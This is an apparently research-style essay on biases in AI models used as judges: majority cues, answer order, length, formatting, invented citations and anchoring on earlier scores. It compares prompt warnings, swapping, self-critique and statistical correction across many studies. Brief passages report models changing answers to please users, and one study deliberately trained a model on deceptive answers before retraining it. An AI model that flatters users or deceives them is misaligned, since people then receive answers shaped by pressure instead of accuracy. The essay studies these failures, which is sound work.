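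That leaves less for an added sentence to correct, at least on these three biases. Every prompt in the study already told the judge to ignore the order, the length and the names, so the results don't show whether the newer models would do as well without that instruction. All five newer judges were still biased against a better answer when it contained padding, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had favoured padding. A warning written in 2024 to stop a judge from favouring long answers could therefore make a 2026 judge worse.

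## What a model does when asked for the majority's answer

With the social-projection instruction, GPT-3.5 scored 0.955 on the bandwagon test because it nearly always chose the answer labeled as popular in the prompt. This is unsurprising, since the instruction was to answer "according to how you believe the majority of people would answer", and the majority cue was, for example, "80% of people believe that System Star is better." Anyone who takes both sentences at face value can choose System Star without comparing the systems.

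### Failed debiasing or a changed question

Sumita and colleagues treat the result as failed debiasing. They wanted the model to better judge which answer is more coherent. Other people's preferences should not affect that judgment, so a perfect rater scores 0. They explain that social projection aligns a model's answers with majority opinion, which makes it unsuitable for biases where conformity is the problem.

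But the instruction arguably changed the question from which answer was more coherent to which one most people would choose, and the prompt already included the answer to that. The cue always gave a majority of at least 60%, so following it was the correct prediction every time and a perfect rater would score 1. By this standard GPT-3.5 did very well, while GPT-4, at 0.255, mostly failed to follow the instruction. GPT-4 may have distrusted the cue or kept judging the answers itself, but the score doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

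Sumita and colleagues' comparison with the human study is uneven, because the crowd workers had to guess the majority's answer, whereas the bandwagon prompt supplied it. The findings would contradict each other only if people given both the instruction and a majority cue had ignored the cue.

The other five CoBBLEr tests used the same instruction without a majority cue. The table shows how much the instruction changed each score relative to the plain prompt. Where a cell has two numbers, they are for the first and second positions.

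| Test | Majority cue? | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwagon | Yes | +0.431 | +0.041 |
| Order | No | +0.023 / −0.007 | −0.008 / +0.007 |
| Compassion fade | No | +0.012 / +0.016 | +0.008 / −0.006 |
| Egocentric | No | −0.062 | +0.012 |
| Attentional | No | 0.000 | +0.001 |
| Verbosity | No | 0.000 | −0.007 |

Without a cue, the instruction changed no score by more than 0.062, and the largest change was an improvement. The instruction lowered GPT-3.5's share of valid answers on the attentional test, but nearly all the invalid answers named a winner in the wrong format. When Sumita and colleagues counted those answers too, the score was 0.004 with and without the instruction. If social projection made GPT-3.5 a worse judge in general, some of that damage should have appeared here. This favours the changed-question explanation, although the tests with and without a cue also differ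 in other ways.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

A cleaner comparison would keep the bandwagon test's answer pairs and delete only the cue. Another would use questions with known answers and a false cue. If B is correct and the prompt claims that 80% of people prefer A, both explanations predict that the model will say A under the social-projection instruction, so the experimenter also has to ask the model which answer is correct. A model that is only following instructions should say that most people prefer A but B is correct. If the cue has distorted its judgement, it will choose A for both questions.

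A good test would include two kinds of false cue. The first gives a wrong answer that many people might really believe, such as that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. A model predicting people's answers could reasonably accept that cue. The second gives a wrong answer that few people would believe, such as a claim that 80% of adults think two plus two is five, and the model should reject it. A model that follows both cues is copying the prompt instead of predicting what people would answer.

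The percentages in the cue offer another check, and the 2024 data may already be enough to run it. A 60% majority is as useful as a 90% one for predicting the majority's answer, but social pressure usually grows with the size of the majority. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) placed a model among six simulated agents that also gave answers. In one version of the test, Llama3-70B's conformity rate fell from 69.9% to 32.6% when the largest group that agreed shrank from six agents to three. There were exceptions, such as Qwen2-72B conforming more with a majority of five than with six in another version. If GPT-3.5 followed weak and strong majorities equally often under social projection, but not under the plain prompt, it was probably answering the changed question.

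The result is equally bad under both explanations for a requester who wants the better answer, but the remedy differs. If the instruction changed the question, it may still be useful in prompts that don't mention other people's votes. If it damaged the model's judgement, removing the cue would not be enough.

### How well models predict people's answers

Without a cue, a model has to work out the majority's answer from what it learned in training. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, measured how well 45 models do this on 20 datasets of human answers, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and labelling tasks. The prompt describes a group, such as American Mechanical Turk workers, and a chat model estimates what percentage of the group chose each option. The score is:

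score = 100 × (1 − model's distance from the human answers ÷ distance of an even split from the human answers)

The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the percentages. Suppose people split 80% to 20%. An even split is 0.30 away, and a model that predicts 62% to 38% is 0.18 away, so it scores 40. (The benchmark averages the denominator over a whole dataset, which avoids dividing by zero when people really do split evenly.)

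The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80. Ten models scored below zero, which is worse than giving every option the same percentage. Larger models did better, but more reasoning before answering did not help. The models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so current ones may score higher.

Social projection requires less precision than this benchmark, because the model only has to name the most common answer. In the example, the model that predicted 62% still named the right majority. A model that predicted 98% would also have scored 40 and been right. But if people had split 55% to 45%, an error of the same size could have led the model to name the minority's answer.

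Chat models also have particular trouble with close splits. Hu and colleagues found that instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, improved predictions on questions where people mostly agree and worsened them where people are divided. Tuned models follow the request better but put too much weight on one answer. Social projection is therefore likely to be less accurate on the contested items that motivated its use than on items where raters would have agreed anyway.

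Models also predict some groups worse than others. Hu and colleagues report that models struggle most with groups defined by religion or ideology, which matter a great deal when the statements concern abortion or gun control. Predicting individuals is harder still. *SocioBench* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used survey records from more than 30 countries and found that models matched individual respondents' answers only 30–40% of the time, and that accuracy differed significantly between demographic groups.

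In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), models matched real survey answers much more closely when asked for the whole distribution of answers than when asked for a single answer. The paper measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. On the US General Social Survey, the divergence from real answers was 0.056–0.090 with single answers and 0.011–0.023 with percentages. On the World Values Survey, it fell from 0.23–0.38 to 0.037–0.046 for the models that produced valid output. The social-projection instruction asks for a single answer. A requester could instead ask for percentages and take the answer with the largest, which would also show the model's estimate of how close the vote would be.

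Those percentages still need checking against real answers. *Beyond Averages* (2026) found that models reproduced average consumer preferences reasonably well but not how much people varied, especially in how many items they would buy. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites work by Ni and colleagues in which models were generally poor at predicting disagreement between human raters.

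### Whether the prediction differs from the model's own answer

An accurate prediction of the majority's answer changes a label only if the model would otherwise have answered differently. The clearest sign that a model's own answer can differ from its prediction is a pilot study in *Social Bias in Chinese Large Language Models under Social Media Expressions* (2026). When models rated how plausible socially biased statements were, 80% of the ratings were 1 or 2. The researchers then asked how many people would agree, on a scale from 1 ("almost nobody") to 5 ("almost everyone"), and the share of low ratings fell to 47%.

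Models may therefore decline to endorse a prejudice while still predicting that many people share it. But part of the change may come from the new scale, since a plausibility rating of 3 does not mean "about half" of people. The change also shows a risk for labelling, because a model that would call a post offensive might, under social projection, give the more tolerant label it predicts the public would choose.

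Models can also represent a mistaken belief that most people hold. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) used a survey of 125 countries in which 69% of people were willing to give 1% of their income to fight climate change, but people believed that only 43% were. Four models estimated this belief for each country, and a model that assumed the belief was accurate would have guessed much too high. With full data about each country, Claude 3.5 Haiku was off by 4.6 percentage points on average, about as accurate as a standard statistical regression. Llama 4 Maverick was off by 7.0, GPT-4o mini by 13.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 14.8. All four were less accurate for poorer countries and those with less internet access.

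Extra information helped some models and hurt others. Given only a country's name, GPT-4o mini had an average error of 9.0 points. When Powdthavee and Geiger added the share of people who were willing to pay, its error rose to 13.8 because it relied too heavily on that figure. The same figure reduced the errors of Claude and Llama to about 5.4 points. Thus, even a true and relevant figure about what people want can make a prediction less accurate. The researchers did not ask the models for their own opinions, so the results don't show whether a model keeps its own view separate from its prediction.

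In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) had five open models answer yes-or-no questions and predict what percentage of language models would say yes. The predictions tracked the actual votes closely, much better than the models' stated confidence tracked the truth. This accuracy could come from good knowledge of other models or from simple projection. The models tend to make the same mistakes, so a model that assumed every other model agreed with it would often be right. They agreed more often than chance even when they had to choose A, B, C or D after reading a string of random characters, where no answer is correct.

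To measure how strongly a model projects, researchers need both its own choice and its prediction of what others will choose on the same item, as Ross and colleagues collected from students in 1977. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) rebuilds that study for language models. The comparison works only if the model's own choices vary, because if it always chooses the same option, there is no group that chose another option to compare with.

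### Voting and scoring based on predictions

Several researchers have applied to language models the crowd methods that combine answers with predictions. An early paper, *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (Goel, 2023), adapted the idea to text from GPT-2 and LLaMA-2. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose by up to 24 percentage points, though in some cases it stayed the same or fell.

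Newer results for voting are poor. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues drew 25 answers per question from each model and chose the "surprisingly popular" one, the answer that received more votes than the models had predicted. On 35 yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, accuracy ranged from 2.3 points below majority voting to 5.2 points above it, depending on the model. One question is worth 2.9 points, so the largest gain is about two questions. No voting method was consistently better than a single answer across the four sets of questions, and all of the methods performed at chance on forecasts of events after the models' training.

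The method relies on a well-informed minority, which Denisov-Blanch and colleagues rarely found among models. They suggest using predicted agreement as a warning instead, for instance to decide when a model should look something up.

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, show that surprisingly popular voting can do worse than majority voting even when some models are excellent. They use past answers to calculate how well one model's answer predicts another's, rather than asking the models for predictions. Suppose two models are always right and two guess between two options. When both guessers are wrong, the vote is 2–2. The two good models always agree, so each one's answer can be predicted from the other's, while a guesser's answer is never predictable. The expected vote is therefore 2.33 for the correct answer and 1.67 for the wrong one. Since each gets two votes,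 the wrong answer is more popular than expected, and the method picks it. In this example the method is right 75% of the time, compared with 87.5% for majority voting with ties broken by coin toss.

Ai and colleagues then built an inverse version, based on what the predictions would have been if each model had given a different answer. In a simulation with two answer options and four models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, the inverse method reached 90.5% accuracy, majority voting 85.1% and surprisingly popular voting 79.9%. The gains on real data were much smaller. With four strong models, the inverse method reached 73.3% accuracy on a set of human preferences, compared with 72.2% for majority voting, and 90.0% on a knowledge test, compared with 89.3%.

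Peer prediction has worked better as a way to reward honest answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score one model's answer by how much it helps a separate, often much smaller model predict another model's answer:

score = log P(other answer, given this answer) − log P(other answer)

If the small model gives the other answer a probability of 0.2 without the answer under evaluation in its prompt and 0.4 with it, the score is log 2, or 0.69. An answer that adds no useful information scores about zero. Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer high-scoring ones. The retrained model recovered most of its lost accuracy, even though the small model used for scoring had only 135 million parameters. Retraining on the verdicts of an ordinary model judge with 7 billion parameters worked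 less well.

The score rewards whatever helps predict other models, so it might also reward a misconception they all share. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs do not cover models that collude.

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used the Bayesian truth serum to train models not to change their answers to please the user. For each true-or-false question, a model wrote 64 responses, each with an answer and an estimate of the percentage of people who would say "true". The truth serum scored the responses against each other, without an answer key, and training made the model more likely to write responses like the high-scoring ones. For one 3-billion-parameter model, the share of answers that changed when the user stated an opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Results on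 the same test barely changed for three of four other models.

The improvement may not have come from the predictions. The peer truth serum, which collects no predictions, reduced changed answers by 15 percentage points, compared with 19 for the Bayesian version. The model was also prompted to predict what *people* would say, but the score compared its estimate with its own 64 answers. Training therefore rewarded the model for predicting that people would answer as it did, which is social projection. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge this substitution as a limitation.

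### Agreement with human labels

These results do not show whether asking for the majority's view brings a model's labels closer to people's. Sumita and colleagues found that the model's choices moved towards a stated majority, but they did not compare those choices with human ones. The Chinese pilot figures show that ratings rose, but not whether they came closer to public opinion.

A model's ordinary answers may already resemble a majority vote. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared models with three human coders using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Models generally agreed more with the coders' majority label than with individual coders, by 0.08 on average. Any competent rater should show this pattern, because a vote removes some individual mistakes, so it doesn't mean the models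 were predicting the majority. High agreement with a social-projection prompt therefore proves little unless the plain prompt does worse on the same items.

Even a rise in agreement could be misleading if the instruction only pushes answers towards the most common label. Suppose the human majority calls 80 of 100 statements "neutral" and 20 "opinionated", with these invented results for a model:

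| | Plain prompt | Social projection |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral statements labelled correctly | 64 of 80 | 79 of 80 |
| Opinionated statements labelled correctly | 14 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Agreement with the human majority | 78% | 82% |
| Agreement corrected for chance (Cohen's kappa) | 0.42 | 0.20 |

Raw agreement rises by four points because the model now calls almost everything neutral, but it misses 17 of the 20 statements the requester most needs to find. Kappa falls by half because a rater who nearly always gives the common label would match most human labels by chance. A requester who tests the instruction should therefore report results for each label separately.

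## Telling a model which bias to avoid

An awareness instruction warns the model about a bias without changing the question, so it avoids the confusion between judging and predicting that social projection can cause. To work, it has to change how the model judges. In the 2024 experiment, one such sentence halved GPT-3.5's tendency to follow a majority cue but did little to reduce the effect of answer order. Researchers have since tried longer and more specific warnings on newer models, usually scoring the results against an answer key.

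### What a warning can change

A hypothetical judge compares two answers for quality but gives 3 extra points to any answer with citations, real or invented. The table shows how different reactions to a warning about citations would affect its verdicts on two pairs. In one pair the cited answer is really 2 points worse than the uncited one, and in the other it is 2 points better.

| Reaction to the warning | Cited answer is 2 points worse | Cited answer is 2 points better |
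|---|---|---|
| None: citations still earn 3 points | Cited answer wins by 1 (wrong) | Cited answer wins by 5 (right) |
| Citations earn nothing | Plain answer wins by 2 (right) | Cited answer wins by 2 (right) |
| Citations cost 3 points | Plain answer wins by 5 (right) | Plain answer wins by 1 (wrong) |
| Only the final result counts, and both have it right | Tie (wrong) | Tie (wrong) |

In the last row, the warning has changed the judge's criteria so that it assesses only the final result and misses the better reasoning in one of the answers.

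On the first pair, a judge that penalises citations does as well as one that ignores them. Many experiments contain only pairs like this, because the researchers always attach the misleading feature to the wrong answer. A higher score then shows that the judge picks the right answer more often, but not whether it ignores the feature or penalises it.

Warnings also differ in how specific they are. Some only name the bias ("be aware of order bias"). Others describe the behaviour to avoid, such as preferring an answer because it mentions a famous university, or give a procedure, such as scoring each criterion separately before choosing a winner. Most published prompts mix these forms, and none of the experiments below compares only naming a bias with describing it.

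### Recognising a bias and resisting it

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, tested six judges for twelve biases. For most of them, the judge compared a pair of answers, then compared it again after the researchers had changed something irrelevant, for instance by adding an invented book citation to one answer. The main score is:

robustness rate = share of verdicts that stay the same after the change

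They also checked whether two of the judges could identify a bias when asked to look for one. The table shows both results for five biases.

| Bias | GPT-4-Turbo: recognised | GPT-4-Turbo: robustness | Claude 3.5: recognised | Claude 3.5: robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority cue | 100% | 63.8% | 92% | 61.0% |
| Emotional tone | 96% | 65.3% | 72% | 66.0% |
| Longer answer | 90% | 91.5% | 100% | 95.2% |
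| Invented citation | 84% | 84.6% | 84% | 86.5% |
| Overlooking faulty reasoning | 52% | 96.9% | 46% | 98.5% |

The biases the judges recognised most reliably were not the ones they resisted best. GPT-4-Turbo identified the majority cue every time, yet it changed 36% of its verdicts when the cue was present, compared with 14% when an unchanged prompt was repeated on similar material. A model can therefore recognise a bias and still show it. A warning could help, but naming the bias may not be enough.

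Ye and colleagues recommend adding "protective phrases" to the prompt, such as an instruction to disregard the identity of the person being evaluated, but they give no results showing that the phrases work.

### A named bias against a general request for fairness

Yin and colleagues ran the broadest test of such phrases. They had Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B each judge 500 items for each of seven biases. The ordinary prompt already included a request for an objective judgement free of "any potential bias", so the experiment measures what a specific warning adds to a general one. The warning about authority bias, for example, was that fake references and academic jargon do not make an answer more correct, and that the judge should not penalise an answer for lacking sources or sounding unsure.

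They compared the warnings with two methods that reconsider a verdict after the judge has given it. In one, the judge writes a critique of its own verdict, with the bias named, and then decides again. In the other, the critique comes from a smaller model that another team had trained to detect four of the biases. These are averages for the three judges, with changes in percentage points:

| Bias | Score with the general request | Named warning | Self-critique | Trained critic |
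|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority (invented sources) | 67.0% | +15.7 | +10.5 | +6.5 |
| Bandwagon | 91.3% | +2.5 | +4.1 | +2.1 |
| Confident tone | 94.7% | +2.4 | +2.5 | −0.7 |
| Emotional tone | 83.8% | +2.2 | +3.4 | +2.2 |
| Order | 83.7% | +1.6 | +2.2 | −10.8 |
| Length | 88.5% | −0.1 | +6.9 | +6.3 |
| Formatting | 94.7% | −0.6 | +2.4 | −2.1 |

The order score is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the answers swap places. The others are accuracy.

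Across 21 pairings of judge and bias, the warning raised the score in 13, lowered it in seven and left one unchanged. Many of these changes are too small to interpret. Claude's score for self-critique on the order test appears in the paper as both 91.8% and 92.6%, so differences of a point or less could easily be noise.

The gain on invented sources is far larger. Under the general request, Claude got 106 of the 500 items wrong. The named warning corrected 62 of them and, judging by the totals, made only three correct verdicts wrong. Self-critique corrected 28. In a typical failure, Claude noted in its critique that a cited paper on vaccines and autism was fraudulent, then accepted the answer that repeated the paper's claim because that answer "more directly answers the question". Yin and colleagues' explanation is that the warning worked better here because it came before the judge had a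 verdict to defend.

However, the design favours warnings. In the authority test, the wrong answer was always the one with invented sources, and the researchers had also rewritten the right answer in a more casual style. A judge that rejected every answer with sources would have scored 100%. For order and bandwagon bias, the ordinary published prompt asks for the factually correct answer, while the warning prompt also asks how closely each answer follows the instruction, so some of the change on those two tests may come from this added criterion.

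These percentages also come from items built to contain the bias. Gemma's accuracy on invented sources rose by 24 points, but if only 5% of a requester's pairs contain invented sources, that gain would raise overall accuracy by about 1.2 points.

### Damage that a warning can undo

A warning can restore accuracy only if the bias had lowered it. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy before and after adding a false cue, so any drop is easy to see. Five models judged pairs of answers that people had already ranked, and also answered chemistry questions with ten options. The cue attributed a wrong answer either to most people or to an expert.

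The first remedy was a prompt that warned about four biases at once, with lines such as "Don't let popular opinions sway your judgment." The second asked the model to check its reasoning for bias but didn't name any specific biases. The third gave five worked examples for each bias. The table shows average accuracy.

| Test | No cue | Cue | Cue and named warnings | Cue and general self-check | Cue and worked examples |
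|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority cue, ranked pairs | 64% | 47% | 66% | 57% | 74% |
| Majority cue, chemistry | 50% | 50% | 48% | 58% | 54% |
| Expert cue, ranked pairs | 65% | 64% | 66% | 65% | 78% |
| Expert cue, chemistry | 55% | 39% | 53% | 55% | 51% |

The named warnings brought accuracy back to roughly its original level in the two rows where the cue had lowered it substantially, and changed it little in the other two. A requester would hope for this pattern, but some losses don't show in the averages. On chemistry with a majority cue, Llama 3.3 lost 12 points with the warnings while DeepSeek-R1 gained 8.

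On the ranked pairs, the worked examples raised accuracy well above its level without any cue, which ignoring the cue cannot explain. In the examples that the paper prints for these two cues, the majority or the expert always supports a wrong option, so the models may have learned to reject whatever the cue recommends. Rejecting a wrong answer always leaves the right one when there are only two, but it eliminates just one of the ten options in the chemistry questions, where scores stayed within a few points of the original level.

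The warning about order had almost no effect. It told the model to give every option equal attention and, if necessary, to "shuffle the order mentally", but average accuracy changed by no more than 2 points for any position. The prompt relied on the model to do the shuffling, which a program could carry out by swapping the answers and repeating the question.

### When the judge has seen an earlier score

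Some systems revise a text repeatedly until a judge accepts it, and leave earlier scores in the judge's prompt. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), judges scored texts from 0 to 5, sometimes with a random earlier score below the pass mark of 4 in the prompt. Seven of eight models gave lower scores when the prompt included an earlier score.

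The researchers then tried two remedies with GPT-4.1 on a single summary. In one, they warned the model to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and other revision details. In the other, they asked it to analyse each criterion step by step before scoring.

| Prompt | Score with no revision details | Score with an earlier score shown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 |
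| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 |
| Reasons first | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 |

The warning made GPT-4.1 more lenient but left it just as susceptible to an earlier score. When an earlier score was shown, the warning raised GPT-4.1's scores from 3.817 to 4.043, which taken alone would suggest that it had removed half of the earlier score's effect. But it raised scores by even more when no earlier score was shown.

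With the ordinary prompt, each additional point in the earlier score raised the new score by about 0.27. With the warning, the size of the earlier score no longer mattered, but including an earlier score still lowered the new one. Part of the remaining drop may come from the attempt number, which also showed that the text was a revision.

A second test by Kapetanovic and colleagues gave a better result. GPT-4.1 sorted 219 business messages into three compliance categories, with or without an incorrect earlier label in the prompt. The wrong label cut accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5% with the ordinary prompt, and from 68.0% to 62.6% when the model had to give reasons first. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% in both conditions. Compared with the ordinary prompt, the warning lowered accuracy by about 2 points when the wrong label was absent and raised it by about 6 when it was present. The 95%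 interval for the label's effect with the warning runs from −5.0 to +4.6 points, so the label may still have had some influence.

The warning also added only 6% to the length of each call in the scoring test, compared with 18% for reasons. Deleting the earlier score adds even less and leaves the model nothing to disregard. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend deleting it wherever the workflow allows.

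An unwanted feature is harder to delete when it runs through the whole text, as writing style does. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), the grading prompt told two models not to penalize grammar, spelling, writing style or informal language. Both still marked some writing styles down, with effects from medium to very large. The instruction was clearly not enough, but only a comparison with the same prompt without it could show whether it helped at all.

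### Judges that stop seeing real differences

A warning can remove a bias and make the judge less useful at the same time. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, tested this with citations and with judges that could also declare a tie. They used five prompts of increasing strictness:

1. Choose the better answer.
2. The same, with a warning about citations.
3. Judge quality and ignore citations.
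4. Put correctness first.
5. Declare a tie unless strict conditions are met.

At first, GPT-5.5 preferred the answer with citations 86% of the time when two answers had identical content. Stricter prompts suppressed this preference, and the judges' accuracy stayed at 93% or more on pairs where one answer was clearly wrong. In some of those pairs, the correct answer had citations and the wrong one did not, so the judges had not simply begun to reject answers with citations.

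The harm appeared on 100 pairs with a subtler difference. Both answers reached the correct result, but the cited one left out or weakened a step in the evidence. Two human annotators both preferred the plain answer on 91 of these pairs. With the first prompt, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the plain answer every time, so a warning had no mistakes to correct. With the fourth prompt, Claude chose it only 71.5% of the time and DeepSeek V4-Flash 79%, and the rest of their verdicts were ties. Claude declared ties on 42 pairs and DeepSeek on 33, but people considered only about five of each model's tied pairs to be ties.

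The fifth prompt reduced correct choices to between 2% and 15%, but it was a stress test that practically required ties. The fourth is more worrying because it resembles instructions people use. On another 50 financial questions, all three judges chose correctly 88% to 98% of the time with the first three prompts, but DeepSeek fell to 46% with the fourth. Warning about citations did little harm on these questions, but telling the judge that correctness came first did much more because both answers were correct.

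Zhao and colleagues avoided the loss with a two-call procedure. The first call rewrites each answer as a record without citations, keeping the final result and noting how complete and specific the evidence is. The second compares the records. Judges then chose the better answer 96.5% to 100% of the time and never chose the worse answer, which had citations. The procedure cost five to six times as much as a single call. Because the first call also notes missing evidence, it does part of the judging, and this may have helped as much as removing the citations.

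Training a model to avoid a bias can also overcorrect. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examined reward models, which score answers so that another model can learn from the scores. Developers had trained some of them on data chosen to remove a preference for long answers. This could create the opposite bias, with short wrong answers scoring above correct ones.

### Swapping, reasons and statistical correction

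Requesters have other ways to reduce these biases. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared several of them on five judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The strategies closest to a bias warning, which was not tested, were two changes to the prompt. One added a scoring rubric with five criteria, and the other required the judge to reason step by step before its verdict. The table gives average agreement with human labels on pairs from MT-Bench, which contains ordinary chatbot answers, and LLMBar, which pairs a clearly better answer with a superficially appealing one.

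| Strategy | Calls per pair | MT-Bench | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 1 | 63.5% | 75.5% |
| Rubric | 1 | 64.5% | 74.1% |
| Step-by-step reasons first | 1 | 65.7% | 80.1% |
| Swap the order, tie if the verdicts differ | 2 | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Rubric, reasons and swap | 2 | 68.2% | 70.9% |

Reasoning first was the only strategy that clearly raised the average on LLMBar. It helped Claude most, raising its score from 74% to 87%. The full combination did best on MT-Bench, where it added 11.5 points for Claude and 7.5 for Gemini Flash but almost nothing for Gemini Pro or GPT-4o.

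Swapping the answers lowered accuracy on LLMBar because of the tie rule. If a judge changes its verdict on 12 of 100 pairs when the answers swap places, a single call would get about six of those right by chance. The tie rule marks all 12 as ties, which is wrong because every pair has a real winner. Accuracy therefore falls by about six points, which is roughly the average loss. A requester can avoid this by averaging the judge's confidence across the two orders, since one answer wins unless the average is exactly even.

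Soumik also measured bias directly, on pairs that should have ended in a tie:

bias score = share of verdicts for the answer with the feature − share for the other answer

By this measure, order bias was at most 0.04 in every judge. The preference for formatted text over plain prose was much larger, reaching 0.76 in Gemini Pro and 0.68 in Claude. Two human annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time on a sample of these pairs, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Having Claude reason before choosing reduced its score to 0.49.

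Better agreement with people did not always come with lower bias. The full combination raised Claude's agreement on MT-Bench from 58% to 69.5%, the highest of any strategy, but also raised Claude's formatting bias slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. A requester who chose a strategy by its bias score would have rejected this one.

Statistical correction leaves the prompt alone and adjusts the judge's output. In *A CaLLM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026), the judge states how confident it is that people would prefer the first answer, and a second model learns from human labels where that confidence tends to be wrong. For any group of comparisons, such as those in which the first answer is longer, the error is:

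error = average of (human choice − judge's confidence)

Here the human choice is 1 if the person preferred the first answer and 0 otherwise. The method checks the error separately at different levels of confidence. For example, if the first answer is longer in 100 comparisons and the judge is 60% confident in it each time, but people preferred it in only 45, the average error is 0.45 − 0.60 = −0.15. Correcting the confidence to 45% switches the verdict to the second answer and raises accuracy on this group from 45% to 55%.

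Across five datasets, the correction raised accuracy by about 4.6 percentage points on average. It reduced the median error by about 64% for order, 60% for length and 46% for favouring the judge's own model family. The competing methods, which included swapping the order and averaging but not bias warnings, reduced it by at most 36%, 22% and 31%. The correction learned from human labels, which gave it an advantage over methods such as swapping, but it also beat simpler calibration methods that had labels. The datasets ranged from 709 to about 74,000 comparisons, and the gains were largest on the biggest ones.

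Kapetanovic and colleagues compared warnings with reasons on the same items and found mixed results, but none of these studies directly compares a warning, swapping and statistical correction. For order bias, the indirect evidence favours swapping, since warnings moved the scores by only a few points in either direction. Swapping does not address invented citations, the problem on which specific warnings have worked best.

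### Biases that the requester has not thought of

To write a specific warning, a requester has to know which bias to expect and often its direction. Existing prompts are a poor guide. The RewardBench judge prompt contained warnings about position and length, but formatting was usually the largest bias among Soumik's judges. The direction of length bias also varied between judges. Llama and both Gemini models favoured longer answers, Claude slightly favoured shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral.

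Yin and colleagues' warning about answer order defines the bias as a preference for the first answer, but Wang and colleagues found that DeepSeek models tended to favour the last one on ranked pairs. This preference grew stronger when the researchers inserted the phrase "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers. Hardly anyone would have thought to warn a model about that effect before seeing the result. *BiasScope* (2026) tries to automate the search for such biases, which could help requesters decide which biases to warn against.

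A general warning can be written without knowing which bias is present, but its results are uneven. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, a majority cue lowered accuracy on ranked pairs by 17 points. The self-check that named no bias recovered 10 of those points, while the named warnings gained 19. On chemistry, the self-check restored all the accuracy lost to the expert cue. It also raised accuracy by 8 points with the majority cue, which had not lowered average accuracy there, so it may have made the models reason more carefully in general.

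The ordinary prompt used by Yin and colleagues included a one-line request for fairness, but invented sources still misled Claude on a fifth of the items. They also tested general versions of self-critique on Claude. On average over the seven biases, a critique that named the right bias raised the score by 3.1 points, compared with 1.8 for one that looked for "any systematic bias" and 2.1 for one that listed all seven without saying which applied.

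The general critique did as well as the specific one on order and emotional tone. It gained 0.8 points on length, compared with 4.6 for the critique that named the bias, although both gave Claude the same chance to reason step by step. It gained 2 points on invented sources, compared with 12 for a specific warning before the verdict.

Statistical correction can also reduce biases that nobody has named, because the correcting model can search a numerical summary of the two texts for patterns in the judge's errors. Naming biases still helped in the CaLLM method, where telling the correcting model which answer was longer, which came first and which model family had written each one cut the remaining error for length by another 32% on average.

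## Differences between a crowd and a model that affect the transfer

Sumita and colleagues call their social-projection results "inconsistent" with those for people. It would be easy to conclude that the instruction works on people but not on models. However, the rater was only one of four things that differed between the two experiments:

| | 2019 crowd experiment | 2024 model experiment |
|---|---|---|
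| Rater | Many workers with different opinions | One model at a time |
| Bias | Opinion bias | Mostly presentation bias |
| Task | Label one statement as neutral or opinionated | Choose the better of two answers |
| Measure | Whether labels depend on the worker's opinion | Whether verdicts follow an irrelevant feature, such as position |

Each of the four differences has two settings, so there are 16 possible combinations, and these studies tested two. Any of the three differences besides the one between people and models could explain the contrast. For example, the bandwagon prompt gave the model the majority's preference, while the crowd workers had to guess it. That difference could produce the contrast even if people and models react identically.

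The crowd measure compares raters who disagree with each other, while most of the model scores compare one rater's verdicts on two versions of the same pair. Social projection can bring the ratings of supporters and opponents of abortion closer together without making any individual rater more consistent, and those scores would not show this improvement.

A cleaner comparison would have people and models do both tasks, with and without the instruction. Koo and colleagues gave people the bandwagon test, but without social projection. A test in which models label controversial statements is also missing, though it would be useful only if models show opinion bias.

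### Opinion bias in model raters

Hube and colleagues proposed comparing workers' labels with their opinions, which requires raters who disagree. A single model gives much the same answers every time, so it provides no opposing group for comparison. Its stated opinion also may not predict how it rates.

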